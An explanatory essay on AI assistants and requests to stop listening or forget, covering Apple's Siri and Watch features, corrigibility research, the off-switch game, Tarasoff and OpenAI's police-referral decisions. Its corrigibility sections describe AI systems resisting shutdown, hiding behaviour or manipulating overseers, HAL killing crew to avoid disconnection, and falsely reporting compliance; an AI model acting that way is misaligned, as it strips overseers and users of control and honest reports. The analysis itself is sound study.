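# Asking an AI not to listen or record: whether it should obey, and how the request can be guaranteed

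## What it means for an AI to listen, record and remember

Voice assistants, smart speakers, AI wearables and chatbots with memory all take in what people say, and many of them keep some of it. Users and bystanders sometimes want that to stop. They tell a speaker to stop listening, ask a meeting assistant to leave something out of its notes, or tell a chatbot to forget what they just typed. Some people think the system should always obey such requests, while others would allow exceptions. Others would have the operator keep records anyway, so that somebody can check what the system did. Some designers would rather build a machine that cannot listen until a person physically connects its microphone.

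Whoever is asking may be a *principal*, a person or organisation whose instructions the system is supposed to follow, such as its user or the business that deploys it. They may instead be a *bystander*, someone within range of a device who neither owns nor operates it. In both cases the request is vague, because "listening" and "recording" each cover several operations. These happen in different places and under the control of different parties, and a system can stop one while the others continue.

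### From a sound to a stored record

Suppose someone in a kitchen says to a smart speaker: "Hey Siri, remind me to drive Anna to the clinic on Thursday." (Siri is Apple's assistant.)

The microphone turns the sound into a signal. This is *capture*, and it happens whether or not anything keeps the signal. It was happening before the person said "Hey Siri", because the device has to take in all the sound around it to detect that phrase. The signal goes into a *buffer*, short-term storage that the device continually overwrites and that may hold only the last few seconds. A small program checks the buffer for the device's *wake word*, the phrase that makes it start processing a command. If the program finds no match, new sound overwrites the family's conversation.

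If there is a match, speech recognition turns the rest of the sentence into text, either on the device or on a company's server. The text then goes to a model, now often a large language model, which produces the instruction to create a reminder. The reminder is a *derived record*, a term that also covers transcripts, summaries, memory entries and inferences. It contains Anna's name, a clinic and a day, and it would remain even if the device erased the sound at once. An assistant with *persistent memory*, information it stores and reuses in later conversations, might also add an entry saying that the user has a friend called Anna who is unwell, even though nobody in the kitchen said she was.

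The operator usually keeps a *system log*, a record of inputs, outputs or actions that the assistant cannot access. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that the company stores transcripts of users' interactions with Siri and may review some of them, and that Siri may also send audio, contacts and location to Apple to process a request. Apple (2025) stated that it keeps no audio of Siri interactions unless the user opts in, and that it labels the data with a random identifier rather than the user's account. Apple can therefore still have the transcript of an ordinary Siri request after the audio is gone. Some logs exist for the user's benefit. For example, Apple lets people export a report of the requests their devices have sent to its AI servers, including requests that began on a watch.

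The last stage is training data, which a company uses to build or improve its models. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (2026), users who opt in let the company collect this information and use it to improve its language products, and outside service providers help with some of the processing and storage. The choice someone makes when setting up an iPhone also applies to new connected devices that they set up with that phone and that have Siri turned on. One person's choice can therefore determine what happens to speech that a whole household directs at a speaker.

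| Stage | What a request to stop would have to switch off | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The signal itself, or the power | The owner, if there is a physical switch; otherwise the maker's software |
| Buffer | The filling of the buffer, plus a wipe of the last few seconds | The maker's software |
| Wake-word detector | The matching of sound against the phrase | The owner, by command or setting |
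| Speech recognition | The conversion of speech to text | The maker, on the device or on a server |
| Model | The use of the text in the current conversation | The operator; the user can end the conversation |
| Summary or other derived record | The writing of it, or every existing copy | The user, wherever an app offers deletion |
| Persistent memory | New entries, or the old ones | The user, through settings, and sometimes the assistant |
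| System log | Logging, or the stored entries | The operator |
| Training data | Inclusion in the next training run | The operator, within whatever the user agreed to |

The owner mostly controls the stages near the top of the table, and the operator those near the bottom. A bystander directly controls none of them, except perhaps through a switch within reach. The stages also differ in how reversible they are. Turning a microphone off is easy to undo and leaves nothing to clean up, but deleting a sentence from a training set after the company has trained the model does not remove the sentence's influence from the model.

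### What the person may be asking for

"Stop listening" can mean at least three things, and in ordinary speech people rarely bother to say which.

They may want the system *not to capture* what follows. Switching off the microphone fully satisfies this request and doesn't depend on any server.

People who ask an AI not to record may be happy for it to process what they say, provided that it keeps nothing. A patient who needs a machine to interpret between two languages wants the doctor to get the translation, but may not want a transcript of the appointment to exist. The microphone, the speech recogniser and the model all have to keep working, but the system must not save any of the conversation in storage that outlasts it, including the system log, which the patient can neither see nor switch off.

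Or they may want the system to *forget* something that they have already said. A *forget request* is an instruction to delete what a system has been told or has heard, and it is awkward because the sentence may by now exist in several forms. Deleting the audio leaves the transcript, and deleting the transcript leaves the reminder about Anna. The request itself is also an input. If the operator logs inputs, the log may now contain both the original sentence and the instruction to forget it. (How often present systems fail at this is an empirical matter, and they do sometimes fail.)

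People can make the request through a setting, a button or speech. A setting works in advance and can be precise, for instance "never at night", but only someone with access to the account can change it. A button works without speech recognition, and if it is a *hardware mute*, which disconnects the microphone or its power, software cannot undo it. Speech is the only form open to everyone in the room, but also the only one that depends on the listening it is meant to stop, since a spoken request must pass through the microphone, the detector and the recogniser to take effect.

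Apple's HomePod, a smart speaker, is the simple case. If its owner says "Hey Siri, stop listening", the speaker stops responding to its wake word. The owner cannot then reverse the command by voice, and has to touch the top of the speaker or change the setting in an app. The spoken request changes a setting that covers only one row of the table, the wake-word detector. It does not disconnect the microphone, since the owner can still talk to Siri after touching the speaker, and it does not delete any transcripts Apple has already stored. Someone who meant "don't capture this" gets less than they asked for, though probably enough for most purposes.

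That command works because it ties one phrase to one switch. Assistants built on language models accept any wording, such as "give us some privacy for a minute" or "pretend you didn't hear that", and the system then has to map each wording to a particular action at a particular stage. Apple is moving the HomePod in this direction. The third beta of its 27.3 software brought the newer Siri AI to the HomePod mini 2, according to *Siri AI debuts on HomePod mini 2 in the latest beta update* (Appleosophy, 30 November 2026).

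### Siri Recap and Live Rewind

A smart speaker's wake word at least marks when processing starts. Two features on Apple's newest watches need no wake word. Apple (2026) announced the Apple Watch Series 12 on 9 September with a group of functions called Audio Intelligence, which also run on the Apple Watch Ultra 4. Among these, Siri Recap takes notes on conversations throughout the day and turns them into short summaries, and Live Rewind shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text. Both are off until the wearer turns them on.

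The path from sound to summary in Siri Recap is long, and Apple has described it in some detail. A lightweight model on the watch's S11 chip first checks whether anyone nearby is speaking. It transcribes nothing, according to the company's privacy paper, which 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes. When the model detects a conversation, the audio flows into a buffer inside the Secure Exclave, a compartment of the chip that the hardware isolates from the operating system, from apps, from the wearer and from Apple. (Several reports call it the Secure Enclave, which is the name of a different Apple component.)

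The watch then encrypts the audio and sends it to the matching compartment on the wearer's iPhone. According to Apple's support document, the phone decrypts the audio, transcribes it and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, dropping filler words, repetition and hints of tone. The devices delete the audio once they have processed it. The condensed text goes, with some context, to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, which Apple says store nothing. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), a close reading of the privacy paper by a blogger who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, lists the context as calendar entries, whatever is playing, and coarse place labels such as "home" or "grocery store". A model on the servers writes the summary and sends it back to appear in the Siri app with a title and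 key points.

IBTimes UK's *Apple Watch Sparks Privacy Fears* reports that summaries expire after one, three or seven days, depending on the setting, unless the wearer saves or exports them. The wearer can also delete a summary, which removes it from all their synced devices. Once a summary is exported to a notes app, Siri's timer no longer controls how long that copy is kept.

Live Rewind is shorter and more literal. The watch keeps a rolling buffer of sound, and when the wearer double-presses the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch, it shows the last 15 seconds word for word. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims, but if the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it, it goes to Apple's servers, and the saved copy stays. The watch plays a chime and a full-screen animation at the press, even on silent, to alert people nearby. By the time a bystander hears the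 chime, the watch has already captured and transcribed what they said, so it is too late to ask it not to, and they can only make a forget request to the wearer.

Apple included some protections for the other people in the room. The summaries do not attribute remarks to speakers, although a name spoken aloud can appear in one. Filters are supposed to leave out information such as financial data and government identifiers. Summarising pauses while the wearer is listening to something through paired headphones. But only the wearer has controls, which are an on-off switch in the watch's Control Center and a schedule by time or place.

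### How Apple can say that nothing is recorded

Apple says there is "no recording to share, forward, or produce if requested by any party". Greg Joswiak, its head of marketing, told Tom's Guide for its article *People are freaking out about the new 'always-listening' Apple Watches* that a nonexistent recording cannot leak or reach anyone else.

The claim fits the design Apple describes if "recording" means a file of sound that someone can play back. In that design, sound exists only in buffers, and the devices delete it after transcription. They keep the summary, which is a derived record made from the audio before it was deleted. Apple uses the word "recording" only for the sound in the buffer.

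Not everyone accepts that use of the word. The pseudonymous blogger Dr. Drang (2026), in *New Apple Watches have ears*, thought that the company was "slicing the baloney pretty thin". In a passage reproduced in Michael Tsai's collection of commentary, *Audio Intelligence* (2026), he asked whether a transcription isn't a type of saving. In ordinary use, "record" can mean either to capture audio or to store it. Glenn Fleishman, who has followed Apple's security for nearly 30 years, reasonably used it in both senses in Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026). He wrote that both tools "record audio continuously", and a few paragraphs later, listing the safeguards, that audio isn't recorded.

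Apple writes that Siri Recap "doesn't produce a transcript", but by its own account the iPhone transcribes the conversation and then condenses the transcript. A transcript therefore exists briefly, though Apple says nobody can read it. Apple could fairly say instead that the wearer never receives one.

If the design works as described, a thief, a hacker or a court would find no voices on the watch, only whatever summaries the wearer still had. A drawback that gets less attention is that nobody can check a summary against the audio once the audio is gone. Apple warns that summaries may omit or misunderstand important details, and a person misrepresented by one can appeal only to other people's memories. The absence of a sound file also does little for someone who says "please don't record this" because they don't want the content to get around. Whether that absence matters to a court is unsettled,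 since some US states require everyone in a private conversation to consent before anyone records or intercepts it.

### The 404 Media test

Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* that Apple released the first developer beta with Siri Recap and Live Rewind on 3 November. The third beta of the software, watchOS 27.3, followed on 30 November, and Appleosophy, in *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026), expected a public version in December. So at the start of December, only people with the beta installed could use either feature. The features were also available only in English and in certain regions, which did not include the European Union.

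*With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes how Joseph Cox, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, wore a Series 12 through the Thanksgiving weekend and to a café the following Monday. At home, the watch summarised his partner's therapy session and captured parts of a phone call that his partner took in another room. At the café, Cox chatted with the barista, who did not know about the watch. About ten minutes later, a summary appeared that included how the barista had got a video game cheaply. While Cox sat typing in a corner, the watch summarised the barista's conversations with other customers about their holiday plans, what some friends had done while drunk, and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details.

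His partner read the summary of the therapy session and said it did not accurately reflect the conversation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), a digest of the article. Cox also found errors in other summaries. He found that the Live Rewind chime was sometimes too quiet for people in conversation to notice, while Siri Recap gave them no signal.

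The café result is less clearly a design failure than Cox thought. He based his view on Apple's statement that the feature prioritises conversations the wearer is taking part in over those of people passing by. But this doesn't mean it excludes other conversations, and the same document says that the watch aims at the conversation "most audible to you" and will summarise a lecturer if the wearer sits in a quiet room listening to one. For a microphone, a silent man near a talkative barista is not so different from a student in a lecture hall. Apple repeated the lecture example when Cox asked about the result. The call in the other room is harder to explain this way.

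It also weakens an argument by the commentator John Gruber in Tsai's collection. Gruber held that keeping the feature on a watch, and off phones that people can leave lying around, stops anyone from getting summaries of conversations where they are not present. That may be true if being present means being within range of the microphone, but the other people in the café would probably have defined it more narrowly.

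The evidence is limited in other ways. One reporter tested one watch for a few days, running unfinished software, with Siri Recap set to listen all day, the broadest setting. He did not count the nearby conversations that the watch ignored, so the test can't show how often it picks them up. Because the audio was deleted, he could not measure how accurate the summaries were. Apple may also change the behaviour before release. The test does show that the watch can pick up conversations in an ordinary café between people who had no reason to ask a stranger's watch to stop.

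## The case for always obeying

The simplest rule is that the system stops listening when asked, without asking why or considering whether the conversation is important or whether somebody might want a record of it later. Defenders of this rule can accept that an exception would sometimes turn out better, but they doubt that an AI can find the right ones. They also think that looking for exceptions would take away most of the privacy people wanted, because the system would have to listen to a conversation to judge whether it deserves privacy.

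Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly prefers good judgement to fixed rules, but its *Claude's Constitution* says rules work better when mistakes are severe, when judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the system. Anthropic does not apply this to privacy requests in particular, and it rejects "blind obedience", but the conditions fit such requests rather well. Nobody can fully undo an unwanted record. *REMORA* (2026), which presents a voice-based memory assistant, says recent benchmarks show that language models reason poorly about which disclosures suit which context, even when they can recite a privacy policy. And if an assistant will keep listening whenever it has a good enough reason, a jealous partner could manipulate it by supplying one.

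### Talk that nobody overhears

People who think a device might be listening change what they do around it. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), a study of smart speakers in Saudi homes, participants described muting the speaker, switching it off when a visitor came, and not mentioning sensitive information while using it. One participant who wanted to hide something would press mute or "unplug it from the electricity to make sure that it will not work". These accounts show that some people already inconvenience themselves or hold back what they say near a microphone, and that they want a reliable way to avoid having to do so. The accounts can't show how common these habits are or how much people leave unsaid.

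Even a rarely used exception can take away much of the benefit of privacy requests, including in conversations where the assistant obeys. Suppose an assistant honours 19 out of 20 requests and overrides the other for what it judges to be a good reason. Speakers don't know in advance which request it will override, so a careful speaker has to watch what they say in every conversation.

Obedience does not guarantee this benefit either. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) notes that many people do not fully trust mute buttons, and that this distrust can persist even when the button cuts off the microphone. But a system that is allowed to ignore the button would be unlikely to reduce that distrust.

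Another view is that ignoring the request is wrong even if nothing ever leaks. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) distinguishes control over personal data from "decisional privacy", the right to refuse, pause or mute a device. If an elderly person tells her care robot to stop listening and it carries on, she has lost a say over her own home, whatever the robot does with the sound.

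Wrongly stopping a recording is generally easier to remedy than wrongly continuing one. If a system stops recording a meeting by mistake, somebody can usually write the notes from memory or ask a colleague. If it keeps recording by mistake, someone may read, export or share the result before the speaker learns that it exists, and deleting the file afterwards won't make a reader forget it. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025) also warns that recordings may be open to legal discovery.

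Obeying a request not to record can have a downside. REMORA is meant for people who want help with recall and with living independently, and for some of them a gap in the record could mean a missed appointment or a forgotten instruction from a doctor. Its designers still require that recording be visible, that people can review their records, and that deletion be reliable. Privacy was the first constraint their participants raised.

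### Talking about the AI behind its back

Some conversations people want to keep from an AI are about the AI itself. A family may want to discuss cancelling their subscription to an assistant, and engineers may want to plan how to test a system or change its goals.

The standard term for the property at stake here is *corrigibility*. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. At a minimum, it must:

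1. tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
3. tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage;
4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

They think this will not happen by itself. An agent with almost any goal has an incentive to resist changes to that goal, because it will usually achieve more of it by continuing to pursue it. If such an agent overhears a plan to correct it, it can hide the behaviour that worried people, or start persuading them that nothing is wrong, before anyone intervenes. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

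There is a fairly strong reason for an AI to grant privacy without asking why. If people had to explain their requests, engineers who wanted to discuss correcting the AI would have to tell it so. If it granted privacy only for those discussions, the request itself would alert it. When everyone can have privacy for any reason, including to plan a birthday party, a request reveals very little.

The argument has limits. Soares and colleagues were writing about programmers correcting future agents that could resist them, and someone who mutes a smart speaker to argue with their husband in private isn't correcting it. Corrigibility also doesn't mean obeying everyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a "submissive" one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one (whether bystanders have the same standing as principals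 is a separate dispute). But the usual worry about submissive agents is that someone will order them to do harm. A request to stop listening tells the system to do less, so obeying it gives a malicious user much less opportunity to cause harm.

Soares and colleagues also found it surprisingly hard to design an agent that accepts a stop command. They considered one with an ordinary goal, U_N, which it pursues unless someone presses a shutdown button, and a shutdown goal, U_S, which it pursues afterwards. If shutting down scores too low, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it scores too high, the agent gains by getting them to press it. One possible repair adds a correction to U_S for each first action *a* that the agent might take:

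f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here E means expected value. The correction makes the pressed and unpressed cases equally good in expectation, so the agent will shut down when someone presses the button and won't give up anything to make a press less likely. But the agent also acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only unpressed outcome is heads and its calculation gives 10, so it builds the arm.

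The other failure, which is more relevant to a listening machine, is that the corrected agent will not give up anything, however small, to make sure that the systems it creates also obey the button. For example, an assistant might set up a separate transcription program. When its user later tells it to stop, the assistant might stop while the program keeps transcribing. A request to stop has to reach everything the assistant has started, and with Siri Recap that already means more than one machine.

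Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, claims a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block updates at no cost, and it looks only a short way ahead, so actually blocking them gains it nothing. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the method as a prompt, but these tests are still some way from a household product. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that common training methods combine every norm into a single learned score, so they can't guarantee that obeying the off switch will take priority when objectives conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with a "shutdown request" that could come in any form, which is closer to someone speaking to a device. However, it also makes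 the duty to obey depend on particular circumstances, so it doesn't support obedience in every case.

### The off-switch game

Designers would have to build corrigibility into an AI. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether an AI could have its own reason to let people stop it.

In their game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its planned action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth some amount U to the human. The robot aims to do whatever is best for her, but only she knows U.

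If she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, then waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, is

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

where P means a probability. In words, it is the smaller of two amounts: the expected benefit that switching off would throw away, and the expected harm that acting regardless would cause.

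Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss recording, but their game applies easily to it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that recording a conversation is worth +2 to the person with probability 0.7, because it saves her from taking notes, and −5 with probability 0.3, because she is about to say something she doesn't want anyone to keep.

| What the system does | Recording is welcome (0.7) | Recording is unwelcome (0.3) | Expected value |
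|---|---|---|---|
| Records regardless | +2 | −5 | −0.1 |
| Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to the person | +2 | 0 | 1.4 |

Deferring does best because she lets the system record in the good case and stops it in the bad one, which gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. If the harm were only −4, recording regardless would be worth +0.2, so a system deciding alone would record, but deferring would still be worth 1.4. Once she says "stop", the 0.7 chance of the good case no longer applies. She knows which case holds, so her request means that it is the bad one, and recording is worth −5.

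The gain from deferring shrinks as the system becomes more certain of what she wants. If it were 99% sure that she would welcome the recording, recording regardless would be worth 1.93 and deferring 1.98, so a system that confident has almost no reason to ask.

The calculation assumes that the person knows which case holds and chooses accordingly. Real people make mistakes, which weakens the result. The calculation also assumes that asking her has no downside and that the system serves her interests, not an advertiser's. Only her values count, so harm to anyone else in the room matters only if she cares about it. Finally, it assumes that the system can learn which case holds only from her answer.

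That last assumption is a problem for a machine with a microphone, because the conversation is another source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with such a source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and only then decide. The machine could likewise ignore the request, listen until it knew whether the talk was private, and delete the recording if so. If it always judged correctly, this would be worth 1.4, the same as deferring. Deferring is better only if being overheard is bad for her in itself. If unwanted listening does her 1 unit of harm even when the system keeps nothing, then listening first is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. So anyone who uses the game to defend obedience has to hold, as people who unplug their speakers seem to, that the harm starts with the listening, before any record exists.

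*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) limits the argument further by extending the game to cases where the AI knows things the human doesn't. In these cases, the best play sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the AI tell the human what it knows may not solve this, because when the two can exchange only a limited amount of information, communicating can make the AI defer less often.

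The game therefore shows why a helpful system would often obey, but not why it would always obey. A 2025 proposal by Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, illustrates the difference and builds on the same family of models. Their agent starts out uncertain about a user's privacy preferences and learns from the user's reactions. In their example, someone wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The agent asks whether it may search their past conversations, the user says no, and the agent immediately suggests popular places instead. When the same user later wants a quick lunch, the agent does not ask again.

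That is good behaviour, but the agent treats the refusal as "noisy" evidence of what the user wants, then picks the action with the highest expected value. A long history of consent could therefore outweigh one refusal, whereas under plain obedience the refusal settles the matter. Zhang and colleagues' agent also needs a detailed model of what the user is sensitive about, and they acknowledge the paradox that this model is itself sensitive.

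### The letter and the purpose of the request

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the astronauts Bowman and Poole begin to distrust HAL, the computer that runs their spaceship and can hear everything aboard. They climb into a small pod, turn off its communications and agree that they should probably shut HAL off (Mind Matters, 2026). HAL reads their lips through the pod's window and then sets out to kill both men because it fears that its disconnection would endanger the mission, according to the University of Bergen's database entry on *2001*.

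In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the astronauts never asked HAL to stop listening. They cut off the sound and assumed that was enough, so HAL broke no instruction when it read their lips. If Bowman had said "stop listening", HAL could have switched off every microphone and kept a camera on the window. It would have followed the literal instruction without giving the two men any more privacy.

Soares and colleagues worry about the same gap more generally, where a system meets the letter of a goal but violates its intended spirit. In one of their examples, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which nobody had planned, and picked up the signals of nearby computers.

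A request for privacy should cover every way of getting the information the person wanted to protect. One test is whether the person would still say the system had complied if they knew exactly what it was taking in. Lip-reading plainly fails this test, as does reconstructing a conversation from one side of a phone call or asking another device in the room for its transcript.

It is harder to say whether a request not to listen covers sensors that don't capture intelligible speech. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* (2026) surveys such designs. One recognises household activities using only frequencies above or below human hearing, and another samples a smartwatch's audio at 1 kHz or less and combines it with motion data. A third detects conversations and changes of speaker from features too sparse to reconstruct the words. A sensor that registers only running water is probably fine for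 a couple who want to keep what they say private. But if they want to hide that they were arguing at all, a log showing 40 minutes of rapid turn-taking would reveal it, even without any words.

Reading a request for its purpose brings back some of the judgement that the rule was supposed to remove. The system now has to interpret what the person asked for, although it still doesn't decide whether to grant it. It could use that interpretation to avoid obeying, for example by concluding that she didn't mean the part about her medication. One safeguard is to let purpose widen a restriction but never narrow it. If two readings are plausible, the system takes the one that captures less, or asks before the conversation starts.

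### Learning when to start again

A system that has really stopped listening can't hear anyone tell it to start again. A participant in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), a study of young people and voice assistants, noticed the related problem that the devices are "always listening in order to be voice activated".

The difficulty remains even when a device listens more selectively. CONCORD, the assistant in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026), captures only its owner's speech by checking in real time who is speaking, so it must process a friend's voice before rejecting it. A recorder that switches itself off whenever it detects speech must keep monitoring sound to detect when the speech ends. Either device could satisfy a request not to record if it immediately discards what it checks, but it would still violate a request not to listen.

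For that person, the signal to resume has to come by a route that carries no speech, such as touch (as on the HomePod) or a timer set beforehand. *The Pen* (2026) goes further, with an ear-worn assistant that people put on for a short task and disengage from afterward, so they start each session themselves. Such methods are less convenient. People who power off a smart speaker because they distrust its mute button have to wait for it to restart, and someone who cannot easily reach a button may depend on voice control. They might reasonably choose to leave a wake-word detector running, but the device should explain that choice before it goes quiet.

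The system should not decide for itself that the private part of a conversation is over, because it could only know that by following the conversation. If the pause is on a timer, a light or tone before the microphone comes back on gives people a chance to extend the pause.

### When the system cannot comply

Sometimes an assistant can't do everything a person asks. It may be able to delete a memory entry but not the system log, which the law may require the operator to keep. A colleague may already have a copy of the summary. In these cases, obeying means doing what is possible and telling the person plainly what can't be done and what will still be kept.

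It follows quite directly from corrigibility that an AI should tell the person when it hasn't fully carried out a privacy request. Soares and colleagues' third condition requires a system to repair a broken safety measure or report it, and a "forget that" command that leaves a transcript behind is a broken safety measure for the person relying on it. The second condition rules out deception, such as replying "done" after muting only one of two microphones. Anthropic has a similar standard for when Claude declines part of a task. In a passage that *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes, the company asks Claude to make clear where it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector", though it need not always give reasons. When a privacy request fails, a bare refusal is not enough, because the person needs to know what is still being recorded or stored to decide what to say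 next.

*Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (2025) reports that users are generally confused about when smart speakers record and what the devices capture, so they can't be expected to work this out alone. A good answer from the assistant would cover the questions that *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* attributes to older people: what does it record, who will see it, and how can I stop it? An assistant that cannot see the operator's log should admit that it doesn't know what the log contains, rather than guess that nothing has been kept.

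The explanation can itself reveal private information. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that justifies sharing data by mentioning the user's recent searches for diabetes products, which reveals the illness to anyone who hears it. They suggest describing the type of data instead. An assistant in the kitchen can say that one reminder from this morning is still on the phone, without naming Anna or the clinic.

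If the warning comes before the conversation, the people in the room can still unplug the device or go somewhere else to talk.

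## The case for obeying with exceptions

A man who is about to hit his partner can tell the smart speaker in their kitchen to stop listening, and a speaker that always obeys will obey him too. Most people who object to this still want obedience as the default. They wouldn't let a system keep recording because a meeting seems important or because somebody might later want the notes, but they would let it ignore the request in cases of serious harm. They usually have in mind an abuser who gives the order, a threat to a third person, or a child in danger.

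The strongest reason for such exceptions is that one person's request for privacy can remove another person's protection. In a violent home, the person who decides whether the microphone stays on is likely to be the one everyone else fears. His partner has not asked for privacy and may not feel able to contradict him. If the device obeys every request, it will stop listening when he tells it to, even if she wants it to continue.

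Some people would like a device to protect them in this way. In Android Central's *Does a digital personal assistant have ethical responsibilities?*, Jerry Hildenbrand describes a friend who lived alone and had just bought a Google Home speaker. She was disappointed to learn that it could not call the police if it detected a crime, and she brought up abusive partners and home invasions. Hildenbrand thought that an algorithm could probably decide correctly most of the time, but he still didn't want one making that decision in his home. When she asked whether he would want the feature for his daughters, or for his wife when she was alone, he admitted that he "wouldn't hate it as much then". This was a single conversation between friends, but it shows that a person can want one rule for himself and another for his family.

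### What therapists and doctors may disclose

Therapists already promise confidentiality with exceptions. The best-known ruling on those exceptions is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

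The court held that her parents could sue the therapists for failing to warn her. The majority wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." When a therapist concludes, or should conclude by the standards of the profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

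The exception is narrower than that sentence suggests. A therapist may disclose a confidence only if necessary to avert the danger, and must do so discreetly, protecting the patient's privacy as far as possible. The court observed that patients carry out few of the many threats they voice, and it did not want therapists to report threats routinely. It also drew on the American Medical Association's 1957 principles, which let physicians reveal a confidence where the law required it or where the welfare of the individual or the community made it necessary, and on rulings in other states that had held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

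The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right when they do predict it. The majority accepted that prediction is difficult but called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save. It added that a warning is much less serious for a patient than being locked up. Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, and he rejected liability for failing to predict one.

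Mosk's version looks like the safer rule for an AI, because a system would have to act only on danger it had already recognised, which gives its maker no reason to search for more. If the maker were also liable for danger the system should have recognised, the maker would have a reason to keep every microphone on.

Anyone who defends obedience without exceptions has to explain why people should get more secrecy from a smart speaker than from a psychologist. A fairly good answer is that Poddar chose to tell Moore, his psychologist, whereas a request to stop listening comes before the words it is meant to protect. The court did not require Moore to monitor Poddar outside their sessions to find out what else he was planning.

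The ruling fits a forget request better, because the system already has the information. According to the complaint, Moore's superior gave a similar order, to destroy Moore's therapy notes and every copy of his letter to the police. The therapists' duty to Tarasoff came from what they had concluded about Poddar, so destroying the records could not end it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has just read a credible threat would not be free to ignore it just because the user then wrote "forget that".

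### What AI companies report to the police

AI companies now face decisions like Moore's. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, the user killed two family members at home and then six people at a secondary school.

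OpenAI would refer a case to police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company said it had seen no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* adds that the company weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement causes.

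Sixteen days after the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) explained that the company had relaxed its criteria for police referrals some months earlier, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the newer criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account. She disclosed that the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. She did not estimate how many harmless users the looser criteria would expose to a police visit.

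*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that lawsuits filed by September claim OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. If the global affairs team did overrule the recommendations, a better-worded threshold would not have been enough, because the people closest to the evidence had already recommended alerting the police.

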